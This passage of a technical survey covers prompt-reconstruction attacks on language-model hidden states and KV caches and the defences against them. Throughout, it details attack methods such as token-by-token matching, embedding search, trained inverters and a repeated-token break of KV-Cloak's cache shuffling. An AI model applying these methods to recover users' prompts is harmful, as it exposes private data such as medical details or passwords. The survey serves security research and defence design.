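Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an attack called SipIt. The attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the attacker can try every token in the vocabulary and keep the one that reproduces that state. The second state depends only on the first two tokens, and the attacker already knows the first, so they can find the second token in the same way.

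Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", the prompt is "a b", and the model gives these invented states:

| Position | Observed state | Try "a" | Try "b" | Try "c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 1.1) | **(0.3, 1.1)** | (1.2, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.8) |
| 2, after "a" | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.9) | **(0.9, 0.4)** | (0.1, 0.6) |

This takes at most six tests, three for each position. A 20-token prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes at most about a million tests, although there are roughly $10^{94}$ possible prompts of that length.

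The match doesn't have to be exact. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the two closest candidates at a position, the nearest candidate is certain to be the right one when the error $e$ in the observed state satisfies

$$\lVert e \rVert < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

In the example, the two closest candidates are 0.5 apart at both positions, so the attack tolerates any error below 0.25.

SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered every ten-token prompt from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

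A tenth of the GPT-2 prompts were random tokens, which nobody could guess from context, so an undisguised PIN would be no safer than a predictable word like "Paris".

Thomas and colleagues used the same idea but allowed for the slightly different hidden states that different hardware produces for the same text. They accepted a token if its state was within a small tolerance of the target state, tuned on 50 prompts, and otherwise took the closest token. They also used a language model to pick out likely tokens first, which cut the search to about 100 candidates per position and the time for a 50-token prompt to about two minutes.

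On Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered every prompt exactly from layers 1 to 16, and 99.7% of prompts from layer 26 of 32. Most of the errors came from the shortcut, which sometimes accepted a likely token before reaching the right one, for instance when the writer had accidentally repeated a word.

Some privacy schemes shuffle the hidden states before exposing them, and rely on the enormous number of possible orders for protection. Thomas and colleagues can attack these schemes without working out the order. If the scheme shuffles positions, they compare each candidate state with all the remaining observed states. Only one state depends on a single token, so that state must belong to the first position. If the scheme shuffles the numbers within each state, they sort the numbers in both the candidate and observed states before comparing them.

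In the example, shuffling turns the second state into (0.4, 0.9). After sorting, "b" still matches exactly, but "a" is only 0.1 away, down from 0.64. Sorting therefore makes candidates harder to tell apart, but real states contain thousands of numbers and remain distinct enough to match. With both kinds of shuffling, the attack still recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer. *Hidden No More* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that matching also withstands some defences that add noise.

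### Searching for the embeddings

In the second approach, the attacker adjusts arbitrary embeddings until the model's layers reproduce the observed states, then converts each embedding into a nearby token. PIDI, the attack on three-way splits, ends with this kind of search.

Most possible embeddings don't belong to any token. The injectivity theorem covers only prompts made of real tokens, so a set of in-between embeddings could produce almost the same states as the real prompt. If the search stops there, the nearest tokens may be nonsense. Fan and Wang's search also considers these in-between embeddings, so injectivity doesn't guarantee a perfect reconstruction once the states match, though they argue that it does under ideal conditions.

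In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied prompt recovery in systems where several people each run some of a model's layers. In their main test, the attacker was the last of four participants and saw the states after layer 60 of Llama-65B's 80 layers. The attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews. The best of three older methods recovered 22.8%, partly because it was designed for sentence embeddings and suited the task badly.

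Most of the attack's success comes from two additions. The first is a penalty that keeps the embeddings close to those of real tokens during the search. The second is a form of matching after the search. For each position, the attacker takes the ten nearest tokens and ten more to which a smaller language model gives high probability, and tests them against the observed state. The attack recovered 38.5% of tokens with neither addition, 54.9% with the penalty alone, and 65.1% with the tests alone.

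The attack recovered only 66% of names and other key terms in full, because they often span several tokens. If each token independently has an 88.4% chance of being right, a three-token name has a 69% chance of being entirely right.

Qu and colleagues also tested models that a user had fine-tuned with LoRA, where the attacker knew the original weights but not the changes to earlier layers. The attack alternated between estimating the prompt and estimating those changes. It still recovered 85% to 90% of tokens.

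In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the prompt with a simple search that gave every token in Llama-3-8B's vocabulary an adjustable weight at every position, or more than 120,000 unknowns per position. Even at the first layer, the reconstruction had no tokens in common with the prompt.

They replaced this search with two others. For shallow layers, they adjust the embeddings directly. In deep layers the gradients can become too large for this to work, so they build each embedding from a set of basis vectors and adjust only the mixture, which leaves far fewer unknowns. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, this second method rebuilt a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of rebuilt tokens that belong to the original with the share of original tokens that the attack found. The score ignores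 word order, and this is a single example, but it shows that length alone doesn't protect a prompt.

Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, is simpler. It adjusts the embeddings at all positions together for 2,000 steps, then takes the nearest token at each position. It recovered more than 99% of the tokens in general questions and medical queries from the states after five layers of Qwen3-8B. Recovering a 100-token prompt takes about 40 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

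In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, also after five layers, ActInv scored 99.5%, Qu and colleagues' attack 98.5%, and Dong and colleagues' basis-vector method 88.3%. The basis-vector method was designed for deep layers, so this test puts it at a disadvantage. In a separate test, ActInv and SipIt both scored 99.7%, and ActInv was six times as fast. But Fan and Wang had cut the prompts to a tenth of their length, leaving three or four tokens on average, so the result is weak evidence of how well either method works on longer prompts.

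Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, combined optimisation with matching to recover ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2. At each position, they searched for an embedding, collected the nearest tokens, and ran those through the model until one reproduced the observed state. Raising the number of candidate tokens from 2,000 to 10,000 increased the share of prompts recovered exactly from 66.9% to 97.5%.

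However, they also doubled the number of search steps. In another test, doubling the steps while keeping 2,000 candidates gave about 84%, so the extra steps may account for roughly half of the improvement. Using 10,000 candidates also covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which makes the method close to plain matching. On 100 prompts of the same kind, SipIt recovered all the text and was 27 to 47 times as fast.

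Most of the errors were common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The attack recovered content words almost perfectly. Errors in function words protect the user less than errors in content words would, because a prompt with a wrong "of" or "the" still reveals its subject. Reading a reply through a lens gives the reverse pattern, since function words tend to appear first.

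The attacker also has a way to detect a wrong reconstruction, which someone reading a single layer through a logit lens lacks. The right token reproduces the observed state almost perfectly, while a wrong one leaves a mismatch and disturbs every later position. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect reconstructions than for correct ones.

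### Training a model to reverse the states

An attacker without the weights can collect texts and their hidden states and train a model to turn the states back into text. Luo and colleagues did this in a shared system where the attacker is a participant who can submit text and see the states that arrive at their own layers.

Their classifier works because a hidden state depends much more on the current token than on earlier ones. They compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, the states differed far more at "dog" and "cat" than at any later word. States for the same token therefore form clusters, and the classifier learns which cluster belongs to which token. It handles each position separately, so a mistake at one token doesn't affect the next.

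The accuracy of more than 90% applies when the attacker has plenty of text similar to the target prompts. With text from a different source, accuracy was typically about 20 percentage points lower. Luo and colleagues made up most of that loss by generating training sequences that put tokens in many different contexts. With few queries and no sample text, a more elaborate attack still recovered more than half of the tokens in most tests.

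Fan and Wang got only 43.1% when they ran a version of the classifier on Qwen3-8B. They used a different model and perhaps less training data, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But the results do show that a trained attack depends heavily on its training, whereas matching needs almost none.

*Rep2Text*, by Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), addresses the hardest case, in which the attacker has only the hidden state at the last position. Matching is impractical because the attacker can't confirm the first token before guessing the second. In the three-token example, they would have to test all nine two-token prompts, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that this single state identifies the whole prompt, but they leave recovering the prompt from it efficiently to future work.

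Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to convert the last state into several embeddings, which a language model then expands into text. This recovered about 60% of the words in 8-token passages, about half in 16-token passages, and 30% in 64-token passages. The general topic survived much better than the exact words as passages got longer.

The reconstructions often have the right form but the wrong details. The opening of a page listing people called "Rob James" was reconstructed as a list of people called "Mark Jones". On invented clinical notes, which were unlike the training text, one reconstruction contained the complete note "A. Rogers, 71, admitted for pneumonia, stable vitals." Another changed an 80-year-old with dementia to a 70-year-old, and a third contained only "2.5 kg", repeated several times. Unlike matching, this method gives the attacker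 no built-in way to tell which reconstructions are right.

### Does depth protect the prompt?

Depth affects the attacks very differently:

| Attack and model | What it measures | Shallower states | Deeper states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts recovered exactly | 100% (layer 1) | 99.7% (layer 26) |
| Prompt Inversion Attack, Llama-65B | Tokens | 93.2% (layer 16) | 87.5% (layer 64) |
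| ActInv with half of each state set to zero, Qwen3-0.6B | Tokens | 98.9% (layer 2) | 69.8% (layer 7) |
| Nearest stored example, 36-layer GPT-2 | Tokens | 77.5% (entering layer 2) | 11.5% (entering layer 30) |

The last row comes from Luo and colleagues. They stored one example state for each token in the vocabulary and assigned every new state to the nearest example. This method fails in deep layers because the clusters spread out and overlap. Their trained classifier also got worse with depth but stayed above 90% on the same model. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first method's fall to 11.5% reflects a weak attack.

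Matching works almost as well at deeper layers because the attacker runs the layers forwards, as the user did. Extra layers make each test slower, but Nikolaou and colleagues found that the total time rose only slightly between the first and last layers of GPT-2. Optimisation gets harder with depth because it has to work backwards through every layer. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' single-state attack on Llama-3.1-8B recovered the most text around layers 10 to 15 of 32, presumably because the last position needs several layers to gather information from earlier words.

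Depth matters more when the states or weights are imprecise. Fan and Wang measured the steep fall in the table only after setting half of the numbers to zero, because the attack was otherwise too successful to show differences. Private training had changed the user's layers, so imprecise weights may also help explain the earlier fall in PIDI's prompt recovery.

Measured recovery also depends on whether one counts single tokens or whole passages. Politis and Pappas tried to recover 32-token passages from a 12-layer GPT-2. Moving the split from layer 3 to layer 6 reduced token recovery from 97.4% to 94.2%, but exact recovery of whole passages fell from 43.1% to 13.7%. Both passage rates are close to what independent token errors would give, since $0.974^{32}$ is about 43% and $0.942^{32}$ is about 15%.

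With the split fixed at layer 6, exact recovery ranged from 1.7% to 58.6%, depending on the attack and what the attacker knew. Reaching 58.6% required access to the user's fine-tuned layers and the gradients the server returns during training. The attacker's access therefore affected recovery more than the three extra layers did.

### Learning about a prompt without rebuilding it

An attacker may want only one fact, such as a patient's condition. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) start with a list of possible attributes and find the one that best matches the hidden states. They compare each attribute with short stretches of the prompt, because a single word may span several tokens. The attack needs no training examples that pair hidden states with known attributes.

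The attack's first choice was right up to 99.7% of the time on medical records, 98.0% on airline reviews and 98.6% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Using the same three collections, Qu and colleagues had argued that attribute inference was unlikely to be a practical threat, because long prompts often mention several values of the same attribute. The new results cast doubt on that argument. But picking from a list is much easier than rebuilding a sentence, and the attack can't find an attribute that the attacker left off the list.

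## Which defences prevent recovery, and what do they cost?

Most recovery attacks need hidden states and a copy of the layers that produced them. A defence can keep that copy from the attacker, or it can distort or conceal the hidden states. It must also keep the model fast and accurate enough to be worth using. The defences below protect text that a user sends through a model, unlike the max-entropy defence described earlier, which hides facts stored in the model's weights.

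A defence should also work against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence operates and adapts the attack to it. Several defences look strong only against attacks designed for an unprotected model.

### Keeping more layers private

The simplest defence is to run more layers on the user's own device. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* describes a system from February 2026 in which a home graphics card runs the first and last layers of Mistral 7B and a rented cloud processor runs the rest. To measure the risk, the author trained a small network to identify each prompt token from the hidden state that the cloud receives:

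| Layers run at home before the cloud | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token ranked first | 58.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 34.8% |
| Correct token in top five | 62.0% | 49.8% | 56.6% | 46.2% |

The network was trained on only about 880 examples and tested on 221, although the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Results varied by about 10% either way between runs, so the difference between four and six layers is too small to be meaningful. The overall fall is probably real, but the low percentages are not reassuring, because a network can hardly recognise a token it never saw in training. The author expects more data to raise the figures. The classifier that Luo, Yu and Xiao trained on plenty of similar text stayed above 90% at every depth they tested.

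Each extra layer kept at home adds about 3 milliseconds to the roughly 120 needed to generate a token, most of which is spent waiting for the network. The author estimates that keeping five layers at each end of the model at home would reduce speed by 10 to 15%. Splitting the model at all slows generation much more. The split system generates about 8 tokens per second over this connection, while the home card could run all of Mistral 7B at about 39. A split therefore makes more sense for models that are too large to run at home.

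The author argues that the reply is as exposed as the prompt, because the cloud's output is also only two layers from the end of the model. The experiment didn't measure this, and the two ends of the model may behave differently. In the earlier PIDI tests, going from three to six private layers at each end cut prompt recovery by about a third but reply recovery by only an eighth.

A bigger problem is that the system assumes the cloud provider doesn't have the home layers' weights. Mistral 7B is public, so this holds only if the user has retrained those layers. With a copy, the provider could generate as many training examples as it liked, or use a matching attack, which works almost as well on deep layers as on shallow ones. The author suggests fine-tuning the home layers, but suspects that small random changes to the weights wouldn't stop an attacker who retrains on the new hidden states.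 Nobody tested this on the home-and-cloud system. Qu and colleagues' attack, which estimates the user's changes to the model as it runs, still recovered at least 85% of tokens from privately fine-tuned models.

### Adding noise

The user's device can also add random numbers to each hidden state before sending it. But the server has to continue the computation from the noisy state, so noise that hides the prompt may also ruin the reply.

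Fan and Wang tested noise as a defence on Qwen3-0.6B with five private layers. At a noise variance of 0.1, their attack still recovered 87% of the tokens in general questions. At a variance of 1, it recovered only 3%, but the model's answers were no longer useful. When asked why some people enjoy being scared, the model wrote about whether an investment would be profitable. The amount of noise needed also depends on the model, since at a variance of 1 the attack still recovered 68% of tokens from Falcon3-1B.

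A better design would put the noise where it confuses the attacker more than the model. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, examined whether this is possible with Gaussian noise, the familiar bell-curve kind. The server receives $\tilde h = h + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that sets its size in each direction. For small amounts of noise, the average change in the model's next-token probabilities is approximately

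$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)$$

Here $F$ measures how much a change in each direction affects the probabilities. A defender might put most of the noise in directions that hardly affect the prediction.

Bell's attacker has a list of possible prompts, computes the hidden state $h_c$ that each would produce, and picks the prompt whose state is closest to the one observed. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the model's prediction depends mainly on the first. The device adds noise with a typical size of 0.05 to the first number and 3 to the second. Prompt A gives (1.0, 0.0) and prompt B gives (1.2, 3.0). The user sends A, and the server receives (1.0, 2.8).

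By ordinary distance, B is much closer, so a simple attacker picks the wrong prompt. An adaptive attacker divides each difference by the size of the noise. Prompt A is then off by 0 and 0.93, which is unremarkable. Prompt B is off by 4 in the first number, which noise would almost never cause, so the attacker picks A. In general, this attacker ranks candidates by

$$d^2 = (\tilde h - h_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\tilde h - h_c)$$

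The same thing happened in Mistral-7B. Noise designed against the simple attacker reduced that attacker's success to 7%, while other noise that changed the predictions equally left it at 93 to 95%. The adaptive attacker identified the right prompt 100% of the time at every noise level.

Bell then tried 1,536 combinations of noise type, noise level, model and layer, and none achieved both moderate utility and moderate privacy. A combination had moderate utility if the noisy model's top token matched the original model's at least half the time, and moderate privacy if the best attacker picked the right prompt from about 50,000 at most half the time. When the utility requirement was lowered to 20% agreement, still no combination met both requirements. At 10%, three did, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

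One type of noise defeated every attacker. It adds more noise to the numbers in the hidden state that affect the prediction less. At a high setting, no attacker succeeded more than 0.1% of the time in any of the five models. But the count above implies that the model's top token then matched the original less than 20% of the time, which makes the output useless for most purposes.

This noise also worked against a network trained on the same kind of noise and given the hidden state at every position. The network recovered 94% of 32-token GPT-2 prompts exactly without noise, and none with the sensitivity-based noise. With equal noise in every number of the hidden state, it recovered only 22.6% of prompts exactly but still got 95.3% of individual tokens right.

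Bell also proved a limit on what Gaussian noise can do. Let $K$ be the allowed change in the predictions, $d$ the number of entries in a hidden state, and $\rho$ the size of the difference between two states, measured by its effect on the predictions. However the defender arranges the noise, for some difference $\Delta$ the attacker's signal is at least

$$\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta \ge \frac{\rho^2 d}{2K}$$

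The signal grows with $d$, so larger hidden states are harder to hide in the worst case. But the worst case may be a difference that no two real prompts produce, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain why all 1,536 settings failed. Picking a prompt from a list is easier than rebuilding an unknown one, which makes the privacy requirement fairly strict.

Bell's solution is to redesign the model. In the split-memory transformer, 64 or 128 of the 768 numbers in each hidden state produce the prediction, and the rest serve mainly as memory, which can tolerate more noise. This model achieved moderate utility and moderate privacy together. But its language-modelling loss was between 5.80 and 6.08, compared with 4.23 for an ordinary model of the same size, so it typically gave the actual next token a probability five or six times lower. The gap grew as Bell scaled the design from 30 million to 1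 billion parameters with a fixed amount of training text. Bell attributes the gap to this first version of the design and thinks a better one might reduce it.

### Removing part of the hidden state

The device can also set some of the numbers to zero instead of adding noise. Fan and Wang found that their attack still recovered 86% of tokens after the smaller half of each state in Qwen3-0.6B was zeroed. Their own defence, PriPert, zeroes the numbers calculated to cause the largest error in the reconstruction. With half the numbers zeroed this way, recovery fell to 31%, and they report only a small loss in answer quality.

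They argue that their attack is already adaptive because it compares states by cosine similarity, which they describe as insensitive to zeros:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

This is only partly true. If $b_i$ is zero, $a_i$ drops out of the numerator but still counts towards the length $\lVert a\rVert$ in the denominator, so the zeros still pull the search in the wrong direction. A better-adapted attacker would leave those positions out. PriPert doesn't alter the numbers it keeps, so keeping half of a Qwen3-0.6B hidden state leaves 512 exact numbers. That is probably enough for a matching attack to tell tokens apart, even if it is too little for the search that Fan and Wang used.

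### Making the private layers different

The model completion attack on replies works because the user's fine-tuned tail stays close to the public one. ADMI, the defence that Gu and colleagues propose, trains the two apart. It adds a penalty to the user's training:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \frac{1}{\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(\bar M_t(T),\, M'_t(T)\big)}$$

Here $\bar M_t$ is the public tail, $M'_t$ is the user's tail, and $T$ is the body's output. The penalty shrinks as the two tails' predictions from the same hidden states diverge, while the ordinary training loss keeps the user's tail accurate.

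ADMI protects the prompt with a bottleneck between the head and the body, a small network that compresses each hidden state, adds randomness and expands it again. Training penalises the bottleneck for passing on information about the input. Some of the information it removes is useful to the model, so an adapter on the user's device carries the undisturbed information from the head to the tail without sending it to the server.

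These results are for Llama3-8B on questions about company filings, with each defence at one chosen strength. The first three columns of figures are BLEU scores for recovered text, so lower is better. Answer quality is the METEOR score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, so higher is better.

| Defence | Reply, PIDI | Prompt, PIDI | Reply, model completion | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
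| None | 0.893 | 0.873 | 0.836 | 0.527 |
| ADMI | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.515 |
| MID (bottleneck only) | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.800 | 0.497 |
| DualGuard | 0.860 | 0.032 | 0.839 | 0.510 |
| Zeroing small numbers | 0.748 | 0.550 | 0.808 | 0.527 |
| Noise (DP-Forward) | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.533 |
| Word replacement (CusText) | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.754 | 0.498 |
| Word replacement (SanText) | 0.754 | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.431 |

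MID shows that guarding only the prompt isn't enough. Under MID, model completion recovers nearly as much of the reply as it does with no defence. MID looks almost as good as ADMI against PIDI, a much more complex attack that starts with model completion. PIDI probably does worse than model completion alone because it then adjusts its first estimate until it matches the head's output, which MID has distorted. An attacker who noticed this would stop after model completion.

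DualGuard, the earlier defence by Liu, Wang and colleagues, also trains the tail to differ from the public version. Gu and colleagues explain that DualGuard does this without the body, which then pulls the tail back towards its old weights during the rest of training. With Llama3-8B on general instructions, PIDI recovered replies better with DualGuard (0.986) than without it (0.916).

ADMI reduced PIDI's reply score to 0.017 or less in seven of nine tests. The clearest failure was Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions from the Dolly dataset, where PIDI still scored 0.489. Model completion alone scored 0.757 there, compared with 0.807 without a defence. By the rough conversion used earlier, 0.757 means about 89% of words were right. Training evidently hadn't moved this tail far enough from the public one. A user could catch such a failure before relying on the defence, because they have both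 tails and can run model completion on their own replies.

Training the private layers to be different helped far more than adding more of them. On Llama3.2-3B, PIDI's reply score was 0.009 with ADMI and three private layers at each end, compared with 0.828 with six at each end and no ADMI.

The defence slows generation by 18% and lengthens training by 57% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 25% and 27% on Llama3-8B. Answer quality on general instructions fell from 0.220 to 0.155 with Llama3.2-3B but rose from 0.176 to 0.205 with Llama3-8B.

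Gu and colleagues didn't test ADMI against an attacker who retrains on the protected hidden states. Such an attacker would need some examples with known text, which they might get if a user pasted in a public document or a standard form. The researchers prove that the bottleneck's penalty term limits how much any attacker can learn about the prompt from the transmitted states. This guarantee is useful only if the term is small, but they report recovery scores for particular attacks, not the term's size. Bell also tried a bottleneck, and none of 44 settings gave both moderate utility and moderate privacy. The two studies use different models and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but Bell's result is a good reason to test ADMI against an attacker who retrains.

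### Shuffling stored caches

Shuffling alone is a weak defence, as Thomas and colleagues' matching attack showed. KV-Cloak, the defence proposed in *Shadow in the Cache*, combines shuffling with secret matrices. It splits a stored KV cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens and transforms each block $V$ as follows:

$$C = S\,P\,(V M + A)$$

$S$ and $M$ are secret matrices, $P$ shuffles the rows into a new random order for each block, and $A$ adds a marker to one row so that the owner can undo the shuffle. Sixteen rows have about 21 trillion possible orders. The owner reuses $S$, $M$ and the marker for many requests.

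Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke this in November 2026 with a prompt that repeats a single token. In the first layer, a token's value vector depends only on the token itself, so every row of the block is the same and shuffling the rows changes nothing. Only the marker moves, and it has just 16 possible positions. The attacker collects all 16 versions and subtracts one from another:

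$$C_i - C_j = (s_i - s_j)\,a^\top$$

The repeated token cancels out, leaving only the marker $a$ and two columns of $S$. The attacker works out the secrets from these differences and the known token, then uses the secrets to unscramble other people's blocks. The attacker then looks up each unscrambled row in a table of first-layer value vectors computed from the public model. The attack therefore doesn't need any token to be readable in a middle layer.

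A 2,048-token prompt was enough to learn the secrets in all 100 trials on a small Qwen model. The attack then recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real user prompts, across eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters. It didn't recover the order of the tokens within each block. A language model used to restore the order put only 28.6% of the tokens in the right position and reconstructed one of 602 prompts exactly.

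The tokens alone can still reveal a secret. When Yi and colleagues gave the attacker the surrounding text and a list of 100 possible values for a secret such as a password or card number, the attacker picked the right one 97.5% of the time.

The attacker must be able to access the stored cache and submit prompts that the service protects with the same secrets. When the researchers changed the secrets, recovery with the old estimates fell to 0.4%, but repeating the first stage restored it to 100%. Using separate secrets for each user would therefore block this attack, but wouldn't prove the scheme secure against other attacks.

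Yi and colleagues instead propose applying conventional encryption to the cache's stored bytes. For Llama-3.1-8B prompts of up to 767 tokens, their system, VeilKV, took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache and 37 to 494 to restore it. KV-Cloak took about 33 milliseconds to protect a cache and 51 to restore it. Much of the difference comes from moving the data to the main processor for encryption. VeilKV protects the cache only in storage, because it must be decrypted before the model can use it.

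### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption removes that exception. The user encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, which it can't read, and the user decrypts the result. Every hidden state that depends on the prompt stays encrypted, so the server can't recover tokens from the hidden states, even if the tokens appear in early layers and the server has the weights.

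The main drawback of fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is that it is slow. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported taking 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token input with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for 128 private tokens with the same model size and type of processor, and 25.3 seconds with eight processors. Without encryption, the same step takes a small fraction of a second. The encrypted times cover only the prompt, and each further token of the reply needs another encrypted run.

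The encrypted version also has to approximate some of the model's operations, because the encryption scheme supports only addition, multiplication and shifting numbers around. Developers must check that these approximations don't make the answers noticeably worse.

The security of homomorphic encryption rests on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard, so it doesn't depend on which recovery attack someone tries. But Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, treat the length of the prompt as public, and don't protect against side channels such as memory access patterns.

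An older alternative, secure multi-party computation, divides the data among several computers so that none holds the whole input. It can run fairly large models, but the computers exchange a lot of data at every step, and the protection can depend on their operators not working together.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware slows the model much less. The model runs on ordinary, unencrypted numbers inside a protected part of the machine that the cloud company's own software isn't supposed to be able to read. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at a company called Confidential.ai, measured the throughput loss on Nvidia's B200 processors. It was about 1 to 3% when they configured the software well and 30 to 40% with standard settings. Jain and colleagues' figure for Nvidia's confidential computing mode, a 10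 to 20% slowdown, falls between these results.

The slowdown also depends on how people use the model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that traced much of the overhead to moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports tests on Nvidia's H200 in which the overhead was high for short inputs in small batches. It was lower for longer inputs and larger batches, because computation then takes up more of the time. A busy service would therefore slow down less than a private server answering one short question at a time.

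These benchmarks measure speed and don't include any attempt to recover text. Secure hardware doesn't make hidden states harder to decode, so an attacker who gets past the protection can use every method that works on an ordinary server.
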